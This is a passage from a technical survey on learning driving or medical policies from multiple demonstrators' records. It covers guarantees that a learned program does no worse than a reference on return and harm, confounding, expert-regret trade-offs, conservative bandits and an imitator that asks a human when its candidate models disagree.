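Later work has reduced the dependence on γ. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) gives the best possible rate for finite problems as |X|·C / ((1 − γ)³ε²) recorded steps, where ε is the permitted shortfall and C is a slightly more lenient version of the coefficient. At γ = 0.95, this is 400 times fewer steps than the 2021 rate. With 50 states and an ε of one tenth of the largest possible return, it is about 500,000 steps for Cy and 100,000 for a reference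 with C = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Those constants can be very large. In the 2021 algorithm with 50 states, four actions, γ = 0.95 and a million recorded steps, every penalty is more than 3.7 times the largest possible return. The algorithm then rejects every update and keeps its starting policy, which takes the most common action in each state. The program would therefore copy the majority rather than Cy. The theorem would not cover a practical version with much smaller penalties. The results are more useful for showing how the required data grows with 1/w than for deciding how many episodes to collect.

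Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, note that sharp results of this kind exist only for relatively basic settings. Some extensions are directly relevant to human records. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (2025) proves guarantees for data that someone has partly corrupted. These hold even when the records cover only the reference policy, but the error then shrinks more slowly than with full coverage. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) studies records that give one outcome for a whole episode, such as whether a patient survived. It warns that learning may be statistically intractable when the objective is not a simple sum over steps. Whether at least one harmful event occurs is such an objective, unless the state records whether harm has already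 happened.

### Following whoever is best from here

Let V_k(s) be demonstrator k's expected return from state s onward, and let M(s) be the largest of these values over all k. In each state s, the state-wise best policy does what the demonstrator with value M(s) would do.

Cheng and colleagues proved that this is at least as good as following any one demonstrator. After one step as demonstrator k, the policy reaches some state s′, where M(s′) is at least V_k(s′). If r is the expected reward for the step, then

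r + E[M(s′)] ≥ r + E[V_k(s′)] = V_k(s) = M(s)

At the last step of an episode, the policy's value equals M. Applying the inequality backward from there shows that its value is at least M(s) in every state s. Whenever the policy reaches a state s′ where another demonstrator would do better than k, it switches to the best demonstrator there and gains M(s′) − V_k(s′). At the start, the policy's value exceeds M by exactly the expected sum of these gains.

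The benchmark can be higher than Cy's return even without a switch during the episode. Suppose half of all trips start in town, where Ben earns 90 and Cy 80, and half start on a motorway, where Ben earns 50 and Cy 100. Their averages are still 70 and 90, but a program that picks the better driver for each trip earns 95.

If one demonstrator is the best in every state, the state-wise best policy is just that demonstrator's policy. Cheng and colleagues therefore prefer a policy that looks one step ahead and takes the action with the highest r + E[M(s′)]. This policy also does at least as well as every demonstrator, and it can improve on a single dominant one. Neither policy is always better than the other. In one of the paper's examples, the look-ahead policy moves to a state worth 0.75 rather than one worth 0.70 and finishes with 0.75. The state-wise best policy moves to the 0.70 state and,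 after more switches between demonstrators, earns the maximum. Changing which end states give the rewards reverses the result.

### Why demonstrators have to take over live episodes

The coverage argument does not extend to the state-wise best policy, because no demonstrator followed it. In Cheng and colleagues' example, one demonstrator always goes left and the other always goes right, and each earns 1/2. Switching between them once earns 3/4, and switching twice earns 1. But nobody in the records goes right after going left, so C is infinite. Steier (2026) notes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that reliable improvement is then impossible without further assumptions. If the demonstrators' paths cross often enough, the records may cover the useful switches, and a pessimistic learner can then match the state-wise best policy without new data.

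Otherwise someone has to show what happens after a switch. In MAMBA, the algorithm of Cheng and colleagues, the program starts each training episode and a randomly chosen demonstrator takes over at a random moment and finishes it. The result improves the estimate of that demonstrator's value. The program then runs a full episode alone, and the algorithm makes actions more likely if they look better than M. After N rounds, with s₀ as the starting state, the guarantee is

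E[best J among the N policies] ≥ E[M(s₀)] + Δ − ε − O( β + √(ν/N) )

Δ is the gain from looking ahead and is never negative. ε is the loss if the program's model cannot represent the look-ahead policy. β and ν are the bias and variance of the learning signal. More rounds shrink the variance term, but bias remains as long as the value estimates are wrong. With several demonstrators, some bias is hard to avoid because nobody knows in advance which demonstrator's value M equals in a given state. Raising λ from 0 to 1 moves MAMBA from one-step improvement on the demonstrators to ordinary reinforcement learning, which can achieve more but needs more episodes.

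This guarantee is weaker than the safe policy improvement criterion. It holds in expectation rather than with probability 1 − δ, and it applies to the best of N policies, which someone still has to identify. It also does not limit what goes wrong during training, when the public is exposed to unfinished policies and human drivers have to take control in situations they did not create.

Two later algorithms build on MAMBA. *Active Policy Improvement from Multiple Black-box Oracles* (Liu, Yoneda and colleagues, 2023) introduces MAPS, in which the demonstrator with the highest optimistic estimate of return from the current state takes over. The estimate includes a bonus for demonstrators who have rarely taken over in that state. With K demonstrators, choosing at random requires on the order of K times as many visits to a state as MAPS to find the best one, apart from lower-order terms. A variant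 also chooses when the demonstrator takes over, letting the program continue until it reaches a state where the estimate is still uncertain.

RPI, from *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (Liu, Yoneda and colleagues, 2023), adds the program's own current policy to the set of demonstrators. The program imitates a demonstrator only in states where that demonstrator still does better than it does. RPI's guaranteed minimum performance is never below MAMBA's and rises as the program improves. Both algorithms outperformed MAMBA in most of the simulations in their papers.

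All three algorithms ignore harm, including harm during training. If each takeover caused harm at the demonstrator's recorded rate, MAMBA's random choice among Ana, Ben and Cy would give a harm rate of 3.2%. MAPS would choose Cy more and more often wherever Cy has the highest return, and the rate would approach 8%.

### How the best returns can combine the worst risks

The state-wise best policy can be more dangerous than any demonstrator in the records. Suppose a road has two hazardous stretches. One driver speeds only on the first, which earns 11 extra points, and another speeds only on the second, which earns 10. Speeding on either stretch causes harm 5% of the time, so each driver has a harm rate of 5%. At each stretch, the policy follows the driver who earns more from there on, so it speeds on both. It earns 21 points and has a harm rate of 9.75%. With ten stretches and ten drivers,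 each speeding on a different stretch and earning slightly less the later it comes, the policy's harm rate is 40%, while each driver's is still 5%.

Near-ties also matter more for harm than for return. If Ben and Cy would earn almost the same return from some state onward, small estimation errors determine which of them the program follows. The choice barely affects the return, but the two may differ greatly in how much harm they cause.

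The same proof works for harm if "best" means the lowest probability of harm from the current state onward. A program that always follows the safest demonstrator from its current state has a harm rate no higher than Ana's 0.5%. But its return can be lower than any demonstrator's. On the road with two stretches, the two drivers are equally safe at the start. If the program begins with the driver who slows down on the first stretch, it switches to the other driver at the second stretch and slows down again, so it causes no harm and earns no extra points.

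Combining the two objectives into one score doesn't fully solve the problem. With a penalty of 1,000 points per harmful episode, Ana scores 55, Ben 60 and Cy 10, so Ben becomes the reference. But a program with a return of 100 and a harm rate of 4% also scores 60 and would pass, even though it causes harm four times as often as Ben.

### A floor for return and a ceiling for harm

Keeping the promises separate prevents a high return from paying for extra harm:

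P( J(π) ≥ J(reference) − ζ and H(π) ≤ H(reference) + ζ_H ) ≥ 1 − δ

Pessimism can guarantee this too. The learner subtracts penalties from its estimates of return and adds penalties to its estimates of harm. It then picks the policy with the highest penalized return among those whose penalized harm is below the ceiling. The true harm rate is also below the ceiling, because it never exceeds the penalized rate. The return floor holds if the reference qualifies, since the learner could have picked it. The reference qualifies if twice the harm penalties along its own path total at most ζ_H. Again, only the reference's own path matters, so C is at most 2.5 for Ana.

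The extra promise requires more data because the penalties must hold for every policy at once. Rashidinejad and colleagues note that this makes the penalties larger by a factor of √|X|, which means |X| times as many records. Harm also needs a much tighter tolerance than return. Relative to the range of possible values, a ζ_H of half a percentage point is 20 times smaller than a ζ of one tenth of the largest return, so it takes 400 times as much data if the penalties ignore variance. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes penalties that shrink when outcomes vary little, which should help because an event with a probability of 0.5% has only a fiftieth of the variance of a coin toss.

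The guarantee also covers only the average rate of harm. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* points out that the existing proofs rely on additive returns and the linearity of expectations, so they do not directly extend to objectives that give extra weight to bad outcomes.

### What mixtures of demonstrators can achieve

Before promising a floor on return and a ceiling on harm rate, a designer can check whether the demonstrators' policies already achieve both. A simple way to combine the policies is to pick one demonstrator at random at the start of each episode and follow that demonstrator's policy to the end. The expected return and harm rate are then averages of the demonstrators' values, weighted by the probability of picking each demonstrator.

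Suppose the program follows Cy in a fraction q of episodes and Ben in the rest. Its harm rate is 1% + 7% × q and its return is 70 + 20q. When q is about 17%, its harm rate equals the pool's 2.2%, but its return is 73.4 compared with the pool's 70. The pool does worse because it includes Ana and Cy in proportions that nobody chose. The next table gives the mixture with the least harm for several returns.

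| Return required | Mixture with the least harm | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Ana | 0.5% |
| 65 | Half Ana, half Ben | 0.75% |
| 70 | Ben | 1.0% |
| 73.4 | 83% Ben, 17% Cy | 2.2% |
| 80 | Half Ben, half Cy | 4.5% |
| 90 | Cy | 8.0% |

Up to a return of 70, each extra point adds 0.05 percentage points to the harm rate. Beyond 70, each point adds 0.35. No mixture has both a return of 90 and a harm rate of 0.5%, because only Cy alone reaches 90 and only Ana alone reaches 0.5%.

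A mixture can also be easier to match than a single person. Its C is at most the largest ratio of a demonstrator's weight in the mixture to their share of the records. For 83% Ben and 17% Cy, this bound is 0.83/0.4, or about 2.1, compared with 2.5 for Ben alone and 5 for Cy alone. This mixture has a higher return than the pool and the same harm rate, but needs about twice as much data to match.

### Safe sets built from safe demonstrations

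If every demonstrator's harm rate is below some limit, so is the harm rate of every mixture, because an average can't exceed the largest value in it. This holds even if nobody knows the limit or can define harm exactly. It also holds for several limits at once, if each applies to an average over states and actions.

Lindner and colleagues (2023) use this fact in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*. The demonstrators may pursue different goals that the learner doesn't know, as long as they all respect the same safety limits. The learner describes each demonstrator by the average values of features such as speed or distance to other cars, and treats any weighted average of these descriptions as safe. It then looks for the policy that best serves a new goal among those whose own feature averages match one of these safe descriptions.

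The features allow the program to do something new. If the set contained only mixtures of the demonstrators' complete behaviour, no policy in it would beat the best single demonstrator for any given goal, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest member. But if danger depends only on average speed and distance, the program can safely take a route that nobody recorded, as long as its averages match those of some mixture. This relies on the designer having listed every feature that matters. No point outside the set is guaranteed to be safe, because for any such point one can construct a limit that the point violates and all the demonstrators respect.

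Switching between demonstrators during an episode can take a program outside the set. If the limit is 5%, both drivers on the road with two stretches are safe, and so is choosing one of them at random for each trip, but the state-wise best policy has a harm rate of 9.75%. The set also depends on which demonstrators count as safe. With a limit of 1%, Ana and Ben qualify, and every mixture of the two has a harm rate between 0.5% and 1%. If someone wrongly includes Cy, the set contains policies with harm rates of up to 8%, and a learner that seeks the highest return will choose Cy's policy.

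## Proofs and limits for promises made against several references at once

A designer who can't settle on the pool or on one demonstrator as the reference can make a promise about several references at once. Researchers call at least three such promises "worst case", but for Ana, Ben and Cy, one may be impossible to keep and another has little value.

### Three promises called "worst case"

Let M stand for an environment that fits the records, b for a reference in the candidate set, and J_M(π) for the value of policy π in environment M. The designer can promise that the program will:

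- match or beat every reference in the set
- do no worse than the weakest reference in the set
- keep J_M(π) − J_M(b) above −ζ for every plausible pair of M and b

For Ana, Ben and Cy, the first promise requires Cy's return at Ana's harm rate. No mixture of the three achieves both, so the designer has to add tolerance. If the designer accepts a return 10 points below Cy's, the safest mixture still has a harm rate 4 percentage points above Ana's. At 20 points below, the harm rate is half a percentage point above Ana's.

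The second promise requires a return of only 60 and allows a harm rate of 8%. A program with Ana's return and Cy's harm rate would satisfy it, even though Ben is better on both measures.

The third promise matters when the environment is uncertain as well as the reference. Suppose the records don't show whether a road has good or poor grip, or whether the reference is a cautious driver or a fast one. The last column gives each policy's smallest gap over all four combinations.

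| Policy | Value, good grip | Value, poor grip | Lowest value | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious reference | 60 | 50 | 50 | −20 |
| Fast reference | 80 | 20 | 20 | −30 |
| Program P | 75 | 45 | 45 | −5 |
| Program Q | 52 | 52 | 52 | −28 |

Program P is never more than 5 points behind either driver, so it satisfies the third promise with ζ = 5. A designer who looked only at each program's lowest value would choose Q, which scores lower than even the cautious driver when grip is good.

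### Minimising the gap to one known reference

The method of Petrik and colleagues, robust baseline regret, is the third promise with a single reference. It looks for the policy π that maximises

min over M of ( J_M(π) − J_M(b) )

The reference's own gap is zero in every environment, so the best policy's smallest gap is at least zero. The learned policy is therefore no worse than the reference if the true environment is among those considered.

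The same formula makes the program fall back on the reference where data are scarce. When an action has few records, it turns out badly in some of the plausible environments, so switching to it would lower the smallest gap. With 50 states, four actions, δ = 0.05 and 100 records of an action, the paper's error bound allows up to 46% of the action's probability to shift to other outcomes. Unlike SPIBB, the method needs no threshold for how many records are enough.

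It can also accept improvements that a comparison of separate estimates would reject. In one of the paper's examples, the reference makes a small mistake in a well-understood state, then enters a poorly understood one where it may earn anything from −10 to +10. Correcting the mistake gains one point whatever happens later. The separate comparison rejects the corrected policy because its worst return, −9, is lower than the reference's best, +10.

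Sometimes the best policy has to be random. In another example, the reference earns 2 in one plausible environment and 1 in another. The first alternative earns 3 and 1, so it gains only in the first environment. The second earns 2 and 2, so it gains only in the second. Tossing a coin to choose between them gains half a point on average in each environment, while no fixed choice guarantees a gain.

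Finding the best policy exactly is hard. A computer can find the lowest value of a single policy by working backward through the states and picking the least favourable transition in each. The gap between the program and the reference is harder to handle because each transition affects both. A transition that hurts the program may hurt the reference more, and its effect on the gap also depends on how often each of them reaches that state, which depends on the transitions chosen in other states.

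Petrik and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard by showing that a solver for it could also decide whether a logical formula can be true. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time. Finding the smallest gap of a finished policy is also NP-hard, so an auditor who only wants to check a policy faces the same obstacle.

The problem becomes easy if the designer knows exactly what happens when the reference acts. Then J_M(b) is the same number in every plausible environment, and only the program's lowest value matters. The paper's practical algorithm assumes this, on the grounds that the reference usually produced the records, so its actions are the best documented, and that errors often affect both policies alike. In simulations of customer interactions and battery trading, the algorithm usually did better than the alternatives. A learner that treated its estimated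 model as accurate could do much worse than the reference when data were scarce.

This shortcut suits a single demonstrator better than a group. If the candidate set includes every demonstrator in the records, then every recorded action belongs to some reference. Assuming no error for any of them would remove the protection against an action that somebody tried once and that happened to turn out well.

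### When the reference is uncertain too

The safety argument above relies on a policy whose gap is always zero. With several references, such a policy may not exist. In the road example, the cautious driver can be 20 points behind the fast one, and the fast driver 30 points behind the cautious one, so copying either breaks a promise with ζ = 5. The best achievable gap can be negative, and the designer has to find out how negative before choosing ζ.

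Some references can be added to the set without making the guarantee harder to meet. A program that does at least as well as every candidate also does at least as well as any policy that picks one of them at random for each episode. The same is true of the pool whenever the pool's value is the weighted average of its members' values.

Uncertainty about what a reference does in each state weakens the guarantee more. Suppose an episode has ten forks, each with one side that earns a point. We don't know which side, and we know from the records only that the demonstrator goes left between 40% and 60% of the time at each fork. A program that goes left half the time earns 5 points on average, but the demonstrator might have favoured the scoring side at every fork and averaged 6. No program can guarantee an average shortfall of less than one point, although copying the demonstrator would guarantee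 none if the policy were known.

The average recorded return can rule out some pairs of environment and reference. If the company's accounts show that the demonstrator earned 5 points per episode, then no plausible pair has a reference that earns 6, and the program's smallest gap is zero again. The promise is about pairs because a designer who lists plausible environments and references separately, then allows every combination, includes some that the recorded returns rule out.

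If the required ζ is still too large, the designer can collect more records, drop a reference, or let the program act only where the references agree.

### Demonstrators who knew more than the log

More records don't help if the demonstrators acted on information that the log omits. Observational data once suggested that hormone replacement therapy lowered the incidence of coronary heart disease by 40–50%, but researchers stopped the treatment arm of a parallel randomized trial early because the incidence had risen dangerously. Kallus and Zhou (2018) use this case in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* to explain why a policy learned from ordinary medical records can do harm.

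A hypothetical drug raises a health score by 10 points in half of all patients and lowers it by 20 in the other half, and the two groups can't be told apart from their charts. Doctors can often tell them apart at the bedside, so they give the drug to 90% of the patients it helps and 10% of those it harms. In the records, treated patients score 7 points higher on average than untreated ones, but giving the drug to everyone would lower the average score by 5 points.

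In Kallus and Zhou's method, the designer chooses a number Γ that limits how far the doctors' true odds of giving a treatment may differ from the odds in the records. Setting Γ = 1 means assuming the doctors knew nothing beyond the chart. If 20% of similar patients received the drug, Γ = 2 allows true probabilities from 11% to 33%, depending on what the doctors saw.

A standard way to evaluate a new policy is to weight each recorded outcome by one over the probability of the treatment the patient received. Hidden information makes the right weights unknown, so for each candidate policy the method finds the weights within the limit Γ that make it look worst compared with the reference. It then chooses the policy that does best under its own worst-case weights. The reference again has a gap of zero under any weights. Kallus and Zhou proved that the learned policy is no worse than the reference,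 apart from a sampling error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of patients.

The proof requires that Γ is large enough and that every patient had some chance of each treatment, given everything the doctors knew. The second condition can fail when demonstrators are careful. For example, if Ana never enters a narrow gap in the rain, and rain isn't recorded in the log, nobody can tell from the log what would have happened if she had.

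In the drug example, the correct value of Γ is 9. With that value, the method finds that treating everyone could cost 5 points, which is exactly right, and leaves patients untreated. With Γ = 3, it recommends treating everyone and guarantees a gain of 2.5 points. The records don't show which value is correct.

Kallus and Zhou suggest judging Γ by the recorded variables, for example by asking whether a missing variable could matter as much as age or sex. In a mixed collection, the demonstrator's name is an obvious variable to try. Suppose Ana and Ben each take an action 10% of the time in some state and Cy takes it 60% of the time. If they visit the state equally often per episode, the pooled rate is 20%, and Cy's odds are six times the pooled odds. If the log omits names, and Cy also tends to get the easier trips, Γ has to be at least 6.

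Kallus and Zhou's reference is a fixed rule that uses only the chart, such as "never treat". The doctors in the example do better than that rule by 3.5 points per patient. No program that sees only the chart can match them, because its best option is to treat nobody. A promise to do no worse than a written guideline can therefore be achievable even when a promise to do no worse than the doctors is not, however many records there are.

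### Sharper bounds and a disagreement about them

Kallus and Zhou's bound is looser than necessary because it allows combinations of weights that don't add up to the correct total. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) and *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) give exact formulas for the worst case. For Γ = 9, they give the highest weight to the worst tenth of outcomes under each treatment and the lowest weight to the rest.

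The improvement can be large. Hess and colleagues simulated hidden information of different strengths and measured each method's gain over random treatment. With a true Γ of 8, their method gained 0.66, compared with 0.22 for Kallus and Zhou's and 0.07 for methods that ignore hidden information. With a true Γ of 2, methods that ignore it gained the most, 1.31 compared with 1.12 for Hess and colleagues' method. Both robust methods used the correct Γ in these tests.

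A sharp bound leaves less room for a mistake in Γ. In the drug example, Kallus and Zhou's method stops recommending the drug once Γ exceeds 4.5, while a method with the exact bound continues until 5.7. A designer who mistakenly set Γ to 5 would harm patients with the sharper method but not with Kallus and Zhou's, whose extra caution was accidental.

Hess and colleagues say that maximising a policy's worst-case value is equivalent to maximising its worst-case improvement over a reference, but Jin and colleagues show that the two objectives can lead to different policies. Suppose patients would score between 50 and 70 with treatment and between 40 and 60 without it. Treatment has the better worst case, so maximising worst-case value means treating them. But treatment could leave them 10 points worse off than no treatment, so maximising worst-case improvement over a "never treat" reference means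 not treating them.

Jin and colleagues are right, for the same reason that programs P and Q changed places in the road example. The two objectives agree only if the reference's value is the same in every plausible environment. Hess and colleagues' improvement bound takes the worst case for the new policy and the best case for the reference separately. A negative result still proves an improvement, but comparing "never treat" with itself this way would make it look as much as 20 points worse.

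All three papers cover one decision per patient. Over a series of decisions, the uncertainty multiplies with each one. With Γ = 2 and ten decisions, the correct weight for an episode of rare actions can be nearly 1,024 times the recorded weight. The bounds would then usually be too wide to justify any change from the reference.

### Unknown mixtures of sources

Sometimes the designer knows where each record came from but not where the program will be used. For instance, the records may come from three hospitals, while future patients could resemble those of any one hospital or any mixture of the three. Carranza and Athey (2024), in *Robust Offline Policy Learning with Observational Data from Multiple Sources*, look for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over all the mixtures the designer considers possible.

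Their algorithm is a repeated game. One player shifts weight toward the mixtures where the current policy has the most regret, and the other responds with the best policy for the new weights. They proved that the final policy's regret exceeds the smallest achievable worst-case regret by an amount that grows in proportion to √(s/n), where n is the total number of records. For a given mixture,

s = Σ λ² / w

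where λ is a source's weight in the mixture and w its share of the records. The guarantee uses the largest s among the possible mixtures. With shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, s is 1 if the future mixture matches the records, 1.1 if it weights the sources equally, and 5 if it could consist entirely of the smallest source. This is the same factor of 1/w that a guarantee against Cy costs.

Even the smallest achievable worst-case regret may be large, and more data can't reduce it. Suppose a drug adds 10 points at hospital A and subtracts 10 at hospital B, and the program can't distinguish the two hospitals. It minimizes its worst-case regret by treating half the patients, which leaves it 5 points behind the best policy at each hospital. If hospital A already treats everyone and hospital B treats nobody, the program makes both hospitals 5 points worse than they are now.

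This happens because Carranza and Athey measure regret against the best policy for each mixture, not against what the hospitals do, so a designer who has promised to do no worse than current practice must check that separately. The proof also assumes that every source tried every treatment on every kind of patient, and that the log contains every relevant factor that influenced the choice of treatment.

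### Regret to the best and regret to the average

Another line of research makes no statistical assumptions. In each of T rounds, a learner decides how much weight to give each of several "experts", who may be people or programs. Each expert then receives a gain between 0 and 1. The learner receives the weighted average of these gains and sees each expert's gain. The gains can follow any pattern, including one chosen to mislead the learner.

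Learners of this kind usually aim for low regret to the best expert. Hedge, a common algorithm, gives each expert a weight that grows exponentially with its total gain. Its regret to the best of K experts is at most √(T·ln K / 2) over T rounds, or 74 points for three experts and 10,000 rounds. In *Regret to the best vs. regret to the average*, Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues (2008) asked how such learners do against the plain average of the experts, which any learner can match by keeping the weights equal.

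Typical learners often do badly against the average of the experts. Suppose one expert gains 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on over T rounds, while the other gains 0, 1, 0, 1. Each gains T/2 in total, so the best expert, the worst expert and the average are all equal. A typical learner starts with equal weights and raises the first expert's weight by about 1/√T after its first success. The second expert gains in the next round, so the learner earns about 1/√T less than it would have with equal weights. The weights then return to equality and the cycle repeats. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner falls about 50 points behind a rule that keeps the weights equal.

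Learning more slowly reduces this loss, but the algorithm then takes longer to find an expert who really is better. Even-Dar and colleagues proved that, for a large class of common algorithms, the product of the two regrets grows at least in proportion to T. With two experts and gains of 0 or 1, the class contains algorithms whose weights depend only on the difference between the experts' total gains.

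The proof uses two sequences. In the first, one expert always wins, and the learner needs ρ rounds to raise that expert's weight from at most one half to two thirds. It loses at least a third of a point in each of those rounds, so its regret to the best is at least ρ/3. In at least one of those rounds, the weight must rise by at least 1/(6ρ). The second sequence brings the learner to that step and then alternates the gains, so the learner loses at least 1/(6ρ) in every pair of rounds. Its regret to the average is then about T/(12ρ). Multiplying the two regrets cancels ρ and leaves a constant times T.

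The designer can reach any point on this frontier by changing Hedge's learning rate. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the regrets to the best expert and to the average can be 100 and 100, 1,000 and 10, or 10,000 and 1. With the last pair, the designer has almost no guarantee against the best expert, since no expert can gain more than 10,000.

### A safety net for one reference

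Even-Dar and colleagues avoid the frontier with an algorithm called Phased Aggression. It takes any learner whose regret to the best expert is at most R and initially gives it a weight of 1/R. The remaining weight goes to a fixed mixture of the experts, such as their average. When the best expert gets 2R ahead of the mixture, the algorithm doubles the learner's weight and restarts the learner.

Gains from earlier phases offset possible losses in later ones. In phase k the learner has weight 2^(k−1)/R and can fall at most R behind the mixture, so the phase can lose at most 2^(k−1) points. A phase ends only when the best expert is 2R ahead of the mixture. By then the learner must be at least R ahead of the mixture, so the phase has gained at least 2^(k−1) points. The first three phases gain at least 1, 2 and 4 points, and their total of 7 covers all but one of the 8 points the fourth could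 lose.

The total regret to the mixture is therefore at most one point, however long the sequence. The regret to the best expert is at most 2R(log₂R + 1). With three experts and 10,000 rounds, that bound is about 1,070, compared with 74 for Hedge. A second algorithm, D-Prod, gets a similar guarantee without restarts by measuring each expert's gains against the mixture's.

The mixture can have any fixed weights, so a designer could use the pool's shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. But the constant-regret guarantee can hold for only one mixture at a time, because constant regret to Ana and to Cy separately would mean constant regret to the better of the two, which is impossible.

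Keeping regret to the average small requires accepting some extra regret to the best. Even-Dar and colleagues proved that any algorithm whose regret to the best grows no faster than √T must have regret to the average that grows at least as fast as √T. But the constants in the proof are tiny. If a learner's regret to the best is at most √T, the proof guarantees only that its regret to the average is at least about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ times √T. The theorem describes growth over very long sequences and can't be used to estimate regret in a deployment of ordinary length.

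An exact answer exists for two experts. Koolen, in *The Pareto Regret Frontier*, worked out every pair of regrets that a learner can guarantee. His formula for long sequences gives these values for 10,000 rounds:

| Regret to the favoured expert | Regret to the other expert |
|---|---|
| 40 | 40 |
| 8.3 | 108 |
| 0.85 | 201 |
| 0.04 | 300 |
| 0 | 10,000 |

Reducing the regret to the favoured expert from 40 points to less than one adds about 160 points to the regret to the other. Reducing it to exactly zero requires never following the other expert. A designer who insists on ζ = 0 therefore gives up far more than one who accepts a hundredth of a point per hundred rounds.

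Andoni and Panigrahy (2013), in *A Differential Equations Approach to Optimizing Regret Trade-offs*, solved a version in which recent rounds count more than old ones, so the learner needn't know when the sequence will end. They mention an investor with one cautious adviser and one who takes risks, which is close to the choice between Ana and Cy. But all these results treat gain as a single number, so low regret on return doesn't guarantee low harm.

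### Learning only from one's own choices

Outside of such games, a learner usually sees only the reward of the option it chose. A problem in which it makes such choices repeatedly is called a bandit. Testing an alternative means giving up whatever the reference would have earned, so the learner must be allowed to lose some reward while testing. Research on "conservative bandits" provides such an allowance. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) studies a company that wants to try new strategies while keeping its revenue above a fixed baseline at every moment. The paper also proves that, when rewards are random, no algorithm can do much better than the one it proposes.

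Under the usual rule, as stated in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the learner's total reward after any number of rounds must be at least 1 − α times what the reference would have earned. Suppose the reference earns 70 points per episode and α is 5%. Each episode in which the learner follows the reference adds 3.5 points to its margin above the required total. An untested policy that might earn nothing could reduce that margin by 66.5 points, so the learner has to follow the reference for 19 episodes before it can try that policy once.

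An allowance of this kind permits later failures on the basis of past performance. After 1,000 episodes with the reference, the learner could run 52 worthless episodes in a row and still meet the guarantee. That may be acceptable when the guarantee covers revenue, but if it covers harm, a long safe period would make a dangerous one permissible.

The timing of the checks also matters. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) tests a variant that must meet the condition only at certain checkpoints, and the variant's allowance became negative between them. In tasks with several steps, returning to the reference may not restore the allowance at once, because the learner may already be in a state where the reference earns little for a while.

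Much of this work treats the reference's reward as known. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) assumes it is a known constant, on the grounds that the learner is familiar with its default policy. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) also covers an unknown reward, which the learner estimates from all the data, including data from the reference. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (2026) puts the condition directly on the difference between the chosen action and a fixed fraction of the reference, much as robust baseline regret does. Historical records improve the estimates in that method but add nothing to the allowance, so good episodes logged before release can't offset bad ones after it.

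### What changes with fixed records

The online guarantees and limits don't apply directly to a program that learns once from a fixed set of records. Phased Aggression requires data on what every expert would have gained in each round, but a log contains only the outcome of the action that someone took. Conservative bandits don't require that information, but they must be able to return to the reference at any time and observe the result.

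The one-point regret is also measured over the whole sequence of rounds. If a designer stopped Phased Aggression partway through and released a program with its current weights, that program could lose to the average in every later round, because no further updates would correct it. And the theory assumes that the experts' gains don't depend on the learner's earlier choices, but on a road they do. For example, a program that has followed Cy into a narrow gap can't get the result that Ana would have had by waiting outside.

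With fixed records, the conflict between matching the best demonstrator and matching the average mostly disappears, but the conflict between return and harm remains. The alternating sequence hurts a learner because whichever expert has just done well then does worse. If the environment stays the same, a fixed policy has one value, and the best demonstrator's value is at least the average. A program that matches Cy's return therefore also matches the pool's average, and only estimation error can make it fall short of either.

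## Acting only where the plausible demonstrators agree

Limiting the harm rate requires someone to define harm, and worst-case guarantees about return require a reward for every outcome. A designer can avoid both requirements by limiting how often the program takes each action. The program takes an action only about as often as the plausible demonstrator least likely to take it would, and abstains the rest of the time. It should then not cause anything the demonstrators would never cause, even if nobody thought to list it as harmful.

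Suppose Ana, Ben and Cy all reach the same state, where they choose among three actions:

| Demonstrator | Slow | Detour | Rush |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Ben | 50% | 48% | 2% |
| Cy | 30% | 20% | 50% |

A program that copies one of them at random rushes 17% of the time.

### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, study a program that imitates a single demonstrator who remains available to answer questions. The program starts with a list of policies that the demonstrator might be following, each with a prior weight. The list can be infinite, and the policies on it can depend on everything that has happened so far. At every step, the program does the following:

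1. It multiplies each policy's prior weight by the probability that the policy gave to the demonstrator's past actions, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. These are the posterior weights.
2. It ranks the policies by weight and keeps a policy if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that policy and all those ranked above it.
3. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the kept policies gives it.
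4. With the probability left over, it asks the demonstrator, who then chooses the action.

Suppose the demonstrator is Ana, but the program starts with a prior weight of one third on each of Ana, Ben and Cy. With α = 0.005, it keeps all three policies. It goes slowly 30% of the time, takes the detour 20% of the time, never rushes, and asks the other 50% of the time. Each action Ana takes is half as likely under Cy's policy as under hers, so each answer halves Cy's weight relative to hers. After about seven answers, Cy's policy drops out, and the program asks only 10% of the time. Ben's policy is so similar to Ana's that ruling it out typically takes about 145 answers, or about 1,400 visits to the state at that rate.

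A smaller α makes the program ask more questions but lowers the risk of discarding the true policy. Cohen and colleagues proved that the true policy stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. This bound is 98.5% in the example. The designer has to guess w to choose α. The true policy also has to be on the initial list, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often unrealistic.

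The paper tests the method on a simulated travel agent who picks restaurants for three clients. For each client, the agent decides on four features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star, and says yes to each with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. That makes 3¹², or 531,441, possible policies. A client quits if the recommendations fit some other set of probabilities more than 100 times better than the client's own. With α at 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator averaged about 487 questions per run over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, and no client quit. Only about 12,300 of the steps in a run involved a client request, so the imitator asked a question on about 4% of those steps.

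### How strong the event bound is

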